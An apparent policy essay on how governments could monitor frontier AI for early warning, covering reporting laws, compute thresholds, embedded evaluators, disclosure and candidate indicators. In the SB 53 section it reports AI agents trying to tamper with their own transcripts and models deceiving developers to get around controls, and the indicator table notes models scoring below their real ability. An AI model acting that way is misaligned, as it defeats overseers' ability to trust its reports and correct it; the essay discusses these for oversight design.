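In 2021 most governments learned about AI by convening experts whenever a development surprised them. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, called this too slow and haphazard, and proposed that governments continuously measure AI systems and their effects, partly to get early warning. For example, if research on attacking computer networks with AI began to outpace research on defending them, a government that tracked both could put more money into defence.

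Much of what they proposed now exists, although governments don't run all of it.

| Proposal in 2021 | What exists now |
|---|---|
| Track research and compare countries | OECD.AI and Stanford HAI's AI Index |
| Track the use of AI by sector | Business surveys by the US Census Bureau, Eurostat and others |
| Record harm from AI | The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor |
| Test AI systems for traits that matter to policy | Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI |
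| Track who controls computing power | Mainly Epoch AI's estimates, from outside government |
| Get early warning from large training runs | An EU notification duty and a US rule that lasted 15 months |

Early warning is the least developed part, and the proposal itself was weak there. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine what an ordinary customer could buy rather than seek privileged access to companies' information, though they allowed for some confidential sharing about security threats. But a frontier model gains its abilities before any customer can buy it. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has since signed the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which asks governments to consider mandatory reporting and auditors based inside AI companies.

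Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a monitoring body could fail by producing good figures but having no connection to the officials who make decisions. CISA's lack of access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a similar failure. Whittlestone and Clark advised starting with small pilot projects, each meeting a clear need of particular officials.

### What companies already have to report

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report to the authorities. The US federal government created a reporting rule in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025.

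| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What developers report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty applies since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | That a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ calculations in training | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
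| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |
| US federal compute rule | Revoked in January 2025 | Training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, security measures and safety test results | Commerce Department | Quarterly, under a draft regulation |

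The EU's notification is fast and can come before training ends, because a company knows roughly how much compute it plans to use. But GPT-4 had passed the threshold by March 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate, and so have most frontier models since. A notification therefore shows that another large model is coming, but not that it is unusual. DeepSeek-R1 would not have triggered one, because its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. The Act also exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, which could include a model that only does research for its developer.

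The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, whatever the model's training compute. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel could respond to an efficient model like R1 within days of reading about it. But it would have given little warning of Mythos Preview unless Anthropic or a government tester had told its members about the model.

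California's law comes closest to covering the Mythos case. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, so a summary for the first quarter could have reached the state at the end of March, a week before the release. But the summary covers catastrophic risk, not capability, so a company that trusts its safeguards can truthfully report a low risk even if its new model is far better at hacking than the last one. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fell below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

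SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow too. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Chan and colleagues recount that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. It is debatable whether that falls under the fourth category.

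New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's normal 15 days, but the RAISE Act wasn't in force for any of the test cases. And because its reports will be about incidents, most will arrive after a model has shown what it can do.

The abandoned federal rule would have collected information furthest in advance. President Joe Biden ordered the reporting in October 2023, and on 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft regulation that would have covered training runs planned for the next six months. OpenAI released o1-preview the following day. The rule would probably have missed it, since no model was then known to have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. If the rule had taken effect and Mythos Preview had exceeded the threshold, officials could have known about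 its training run months before the release and later received its safety test results.

### Why compute thresholds wear out

A fixed compute threshold covers less every year, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the low end, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ calculations to reach would take 10²⁵ in about two years. At the high end, that tenfold drop would happen in less than seven months.

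Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction covers more companies, many of them harmless. Barnett points out that developers may also get around a threshold by learning to spread one training run over many small clusters, or by relying on extra computing time when a model answers questions.

Thresholds are still useful for deciding who should report. Governments have reason to ask a company about its models if it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, even if the compute figure gives no warning. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

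Chan and colleagues suggest defining the group of companies by what their AI can do. The strongest duties would apply to companies whose models are at the frontier of research ability, or above some meaningful level of it. This would include a developer that reached the frontier cheaply, but someone would first have to test its models to know that it had.

### Reporting on research inside the companies

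Chan and colleagues find that the current mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies should report. SB 53 seems to have the second problem. It covers internal use but lets each company decide what evidence to include, so the state can't easily compare reports across companies or from one quarter to the next.

They want companies to give governments and independent auditors standard reports on three matters. Some figures, such as how much compute shortages delay research, would help them judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Others, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency gains, would help them detect its start. Companies would also report how they supervise their AI and how they decide to give it wider access.

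Governments could go further and station people inside the companies. The paper compares this with how two American regulators work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervise national banks. A resident inspector doesn't have to wait for a quarterly form and can notice things that no form covers. But the inspector may come to see things as the company does, a familiar problem in banking.

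### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the whole industry.

The first principle would probably improve early warning the most. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or deployed one internally. The company would also disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators. An assessment of Mythos Preview filed on the day it was deployed internally would have come 42 days before its release. One filed when training began would have come months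 earlier, but nobody knew then what the model would be able to do.

Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block releases, training runs or internal use. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Counted from 24 February, a 60-day wait would have kept Mythos Preview out of such work until 25 April, giving testers two months with the model first. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which is too short for much outside testing.

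David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs while small ones can't, and that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports this criticism and adds that safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

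A revenue threshold would address much of Sacks's objection about cost. If reporting takes ten full-time staff who cost $500,000 each, it costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company at Anthropic's proposed threshold of $500 million, but 10% for one with revenue of $50 million. Exempting the smaller company would lose little warning in most years, because frontier training is so expensive. It would lose more warning if efficiency keeps improving at a rate close to Barnett's upper estimate.

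Other critics think the plan is too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. This dispute is mainly about what to do after a warning, so both sides would need much the same data. An international agreement would also need Chinese figures that American inspectors could verify.

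None of this is law. In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei writes that the accord encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators, but that self-regulation is not a complete solution because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

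The Institute for Law & AI describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill in Congress, as a comprehensive safety bill for frontier AI. One of the bill's two sponsors had long wanted federal law to override state AI laws. If a federal law replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with weaker duties, governments could have less data than they do now. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the president to veto any regulation.

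Proposals also tend to postpone important details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for saying far more about overriding state laws than about how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who should do the assessing. A law that requires "appropriate reporting" without settling those points wouldn't produce a usable data series.

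### Public or confidential

*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggests that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months. At present they usually publish scores when they release a model, so a company could be far ahead internally without anyone outside knowing. Cotra also wants to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews. This is a better measure of the loss of human involvement than the share that AI writes, since a person may still check every line of AI-written code.

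Companies could instead report in confidence to an agency, much as a central bank can require financial firms to provide information about risks to the whole financial system. They would have less reason to fear their competitors and could supply more detail. Cotra sees the appeal but doubts that a small agency short of technical staff could interpret the figures fast enough, or persuade anyone when it raised the alarm. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and they need to debate the evidence openly. Cotra asks how well governments could have contained COVID-19 if they alone had seen the data on its spread.

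This is a good argument for publishing trends, but a weaker one for publishing a sudden gain in a dangerous skill. Everyone could take precautions against COVID-19 once they knew about it. Announcing that an unreleased model can break into most company networks would also reveal to hostile states which company's weights to steal. Defenders couldn't do much with the news until they had access to the model or a list of flaws to fix.

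American banks file detailed public accounts every quarter, while examiners' ratings of each bank stay confidential. AI companies could likewise publish a few standard figures and immediately give sensitive test results to an agency. The agency could publish those results after a fixed delay, as when security researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public. If the agency chose the date itself, it might keep postponing publication. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, published its February cyber estimate only after Mythos Preview was released.

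How often AI companies must report their scores matters as much as whether they keep them secret. If Anthropic had to publish its best internal scores within a month of the end of each quarter, the deadline for Mythos Preview's scores would have been 30 April, more than three weeks after its release. If reports were instead monthly and due within two weeks, the February scores could have been public by 14 March, 24 days before the release.

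### Industry totals or company figures

An agency could also publish totals for the whole industry and keep each company's figures secret. Cotra doubts this would hide much, because there are so few frontier companies that people would guess which one caused a change.

Statistics offices have a standard test for this problem, called the "p-percent rule". An office withholds a total if a competitor could use it to estimate another company's figure too closely, for example to within 20%. Suppose three companies use 60, 30 and 10 units of compute for research. If an office published the total of 100, the second company could subtract its own 30 and learn that the largest uses at most 70, which is within 17% of the true figure of 60. Under a 20% threshold, the office would have to withhold the total.

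Industry averages also hide jumps at individual companies. If one of six companies raised the share of its research that AI leads from 20% to 50%, the average would rise by only five percentage points. Governments could avoid this by publishing the highest figure in the industry without naming the company. Rivals might still guess which company it was, but officials and the public would see the whole jump.

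### Statistics offices or testing institutes

Statistics offices are good at things AI reporting badly needs. They write definitions that different companies interpret in the same way, keep every version of a series, and explain any breaks in it. Companies also trust them. US law forbids the Census Bureau from using a company's answers for anything but statistics, and an employee who leaks them can go to prison.

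The confidentiality that protects companies' answers is also the main argument against using a statistics bureau for warnings. If one company's answers showed a dangerous jump, the bureau couldn't pass them to a regulator or a security agency. Its questions also change slowly, and frontier models can reach near-maximum scores on a test before a new survey question produces any results.

Testing institutes have staff who can tell whether a score is surprising and can replace a saturated test within months. They also share results with security agencies, which is much of their purpose. Their weakness is that an institute that relies on voluntary access can miss a model and have a gap in its data, as Britain's did with Mythos 5.1.

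A testing institute is therefore better suited to collecting the data, provided it has a legal right to it. Statisticians on loan to the institute could write the definitions, archive the original figures and check that changes in method aren't mistaken for changes in AI. This resembles the mixed arrangement that Whittlestone and Clark preferred, in which government sets the aims and controls the core data while outsiders do some of the work. They also wanted governments to build their own expertise, because otherwise private interests would pay for the measurements and decide what to measure.

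### Gaming and trade secrets

Once a figure triggers an inquiry or delays a release, companies have a reason to keep it low, and they can do so without lying. If the trigger is a quarterly rise of more than ten percentage points in the share of work that AI leads, a company can reclassify some tasks and report a rise of nine. It can also stop a training run just short of a compute threshold or wait until after the reporting date to run a revealing test.

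Companies would find it harder to manipulate several figures at once than just one. A company that understates how much research its AI does would also have to explain why it gives so much compute to AI agents and why its efficiency is improving so quickly. Evaluators with employee-like access could compare the reports with the original records, and testers could keep some of their tasks secret. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework would assign evaluators to companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one, and would impose civil penalties for false statements.

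Penalties would have to be large. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue collects in less than 18 hours.

Collecting results instead of methods would help protect trade secrets. An agency can learn that a company now needs half as much compute to reach a given test score without learning how the company did it. Some secrets would still be at risk, because an agency holding every company's figures would be an obvious target for spies. It should probably collect only what it will use, and have inspectors read the most sensitive records on the companies' premises.

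### Developers abroad

American and European laws can't require a Chinese company to report what it does in China, so DeepSeek would have had no duty to tell the US government about R1, however low the reporting threshold.

Governments can track AI hardware instead. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. New chips are therefore fairly easy to track, but smuggled chips and chips at military sites aren't. Governments would also learn little from chip data about a developer that gets unusually good results from modest hardware, as DeepSeek did.

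A government could easily test foreign models that anyone can download within days of their release. Such tests would come too late to warn of the first jump, but they would show how soon an ability that one American company has kept under control will be available to everyone. For unreleased foreign models, governments depend on their intelligence services and on what other governments choose to share. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could carry warnings if both sides used it candidly.

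### Acting on uncertain warnings

In the invented example of 40 quarters, only 3 of 15 alarms were correct. An agency could raise that share by following each alarm with a closer test. Scaled up tenfold, the example has 150 alarms, of which 30 are correct. If the closer test confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, 39 alarms remain, and 27 of them (69%) are correct. However, the agency would dismiss three correct alarms, and it would still miss the ten jumps for which the indicator gave no alarm.

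How sure officials need to be depends on what they plan to do. A response is worthwhile if

*probability of a jump × harm the response would prevent > cost of the response*

Suppose an extra round of testing costs $2 million and would prevent $40 million of harm if a jump were coming. The testing is worthwhile if the probability of a jump is above 5%. An emergency programme to repair public networks might cost $300 million and prevent $1 billion of harm, so it needs a probability above 30%. The first alarm has a 20% chance of being right, so it justifies the testing, but the repairs are justified only once the alarm is confirmed.

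These calculations depend on estimates of harm, which are very rough for AI. Barnett argues for extra caution because some developments are nearly impossible to reverse. For example, a developer that has trained a dangerous model may never be able to prove that it has deleted every copy. A government that agrees should act at a lower probability and accept more false alarms.

Officials can also receive a correct warning and do nothing, especially if acting would anger a powerful company or embarrass a minister. American bank regulation fixes some responses in advance, which leaves officials much less room to wait and hope that things will improve. Since the early 1990s, a bank whose capital falls below a set share of its assets has had to submit a recovery plan within 45 days, and regulators normally have to close a bank with almost no capital within 90 days.

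Bank rules that trigger action automatically can fail when the reported capital figure is incomplete. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its reported capital still put it in the safest category because the calculation left out losses on many of its bonds. A government planning responses to AI would need a similar automatic rule, but also someone with the authority to act when the official figure looks fine and other evidence doesn't.

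### Agreeing on thresholds and responses beforehand

Officials could plan backwards from the harm they want to prevent. For cyber attacks, they would first agree on alert thresholds that leave defenders enough time to prepare. They would then write down who must do what when each threshold is reached, and by when.

| Trigger | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A quick monthly test puts a model three months ahead of the cyber trend | Testers run a closer evaluation | Two weeks |
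| The closer evaluation puts it six months ahead | Defence agencies get access, and operators of water, power and hospital networks install urgent updates | Four months |
| The model takes over a well-defended test network without help | Wider release waits until defenders report that they are ready | Review every 30 days |

By Epoch AI's estimates, Mythos Preview would have passed the second trigger and GPT-5.5 would have been close to the first. Thresholds are easy to fit to known cases, so these results are weak evidence of how well the plan would have worked. A fair test would start with the next models.

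The companies affected should see the triggers and comment on them before they take effect, because a dispute about definitions is easier to settle when no model is waiting for release. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's leaders want something similar across the industry, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross the next capability threshold. An agency would also need to recalculate its thresholds on fixed dates as the trend changes. Otherwise, it could raise a threshold just as a favoured company's model approached it. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that a poorly designed system could let a government slow every company but one. The agency would also need to publish how many alarms it raised and how many proved correct.

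A drill would show whether the plan works. The institute could send a simulated alarm and record how long it takes to reach a water company. If it takes three weeks, shortening that delay will help more than any improvement to the indicator.

### Candidate indicators

The table combines the evidence on each measure, and no government or researcher has proposed this list. The frequencies and lags are suggestions. "Institute" means a government testing institute with a legal right to the data, and "lag" means the time until publication. For sensitive figures, an immediate confidential report would come before publication.

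| Indicator | Source | Collector | Frequency | Publication lag | Jump it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal score on each dangerous-capability test | Companies' newest models | Institute, with its own checks | Monthly | 2 weeks for broad scores, 90 days for sensitive details | Sudden gains in one domain, such as hacking | Tests saturate, and models can score below their real ability |
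| Progress on the component skills of a dangerous task | The same models | Institute | At each internal deployment | 90 days | Sudden success on long tasks | Testers may choose the wrong skills |
| Pretraining loss compared with the company's own forecast | Training records | Institute | At the end of each large run | 1 month | Broad gains from better pretraining | Misses gains from later training, as with o1 |
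| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Company experiments and forecasts | Institute | Quarterly | 1 month | Gains from better methods | Small experiments may not work at full scale |
| Share of research that AI leads, and of code changes that it both writes and reviews | Company records, checked by embedded evaluators | Institute, with definitions from a statistics office | Monthly | 1 month, as the industry's highest figure | Faster progress through research automation | Companies can reclassify work |
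| Planned large training runs, and how companies divide their compute | Companies and cloud providers | Institute | Before each run, then quarterly | 3 months, as totals where confidentiality allows | Gains from much larger runs or more AI research | Doesn't show which abilities will improve |
| Serious incidents during internal use | Companies, evaluators and whistleblowers | Incident office shared with security agencies | Within 72 hours | 1 month | Abilities or behaviour that no test covered | Comes after the ability exists, and companies may not notice or report it |
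| Dangerous-capability scores of downloadable foreign models | Public releases | Institute | At each major release | 2 weeks | Spread of an ability beyond the companies that report | Too late for the first model to have the ability |
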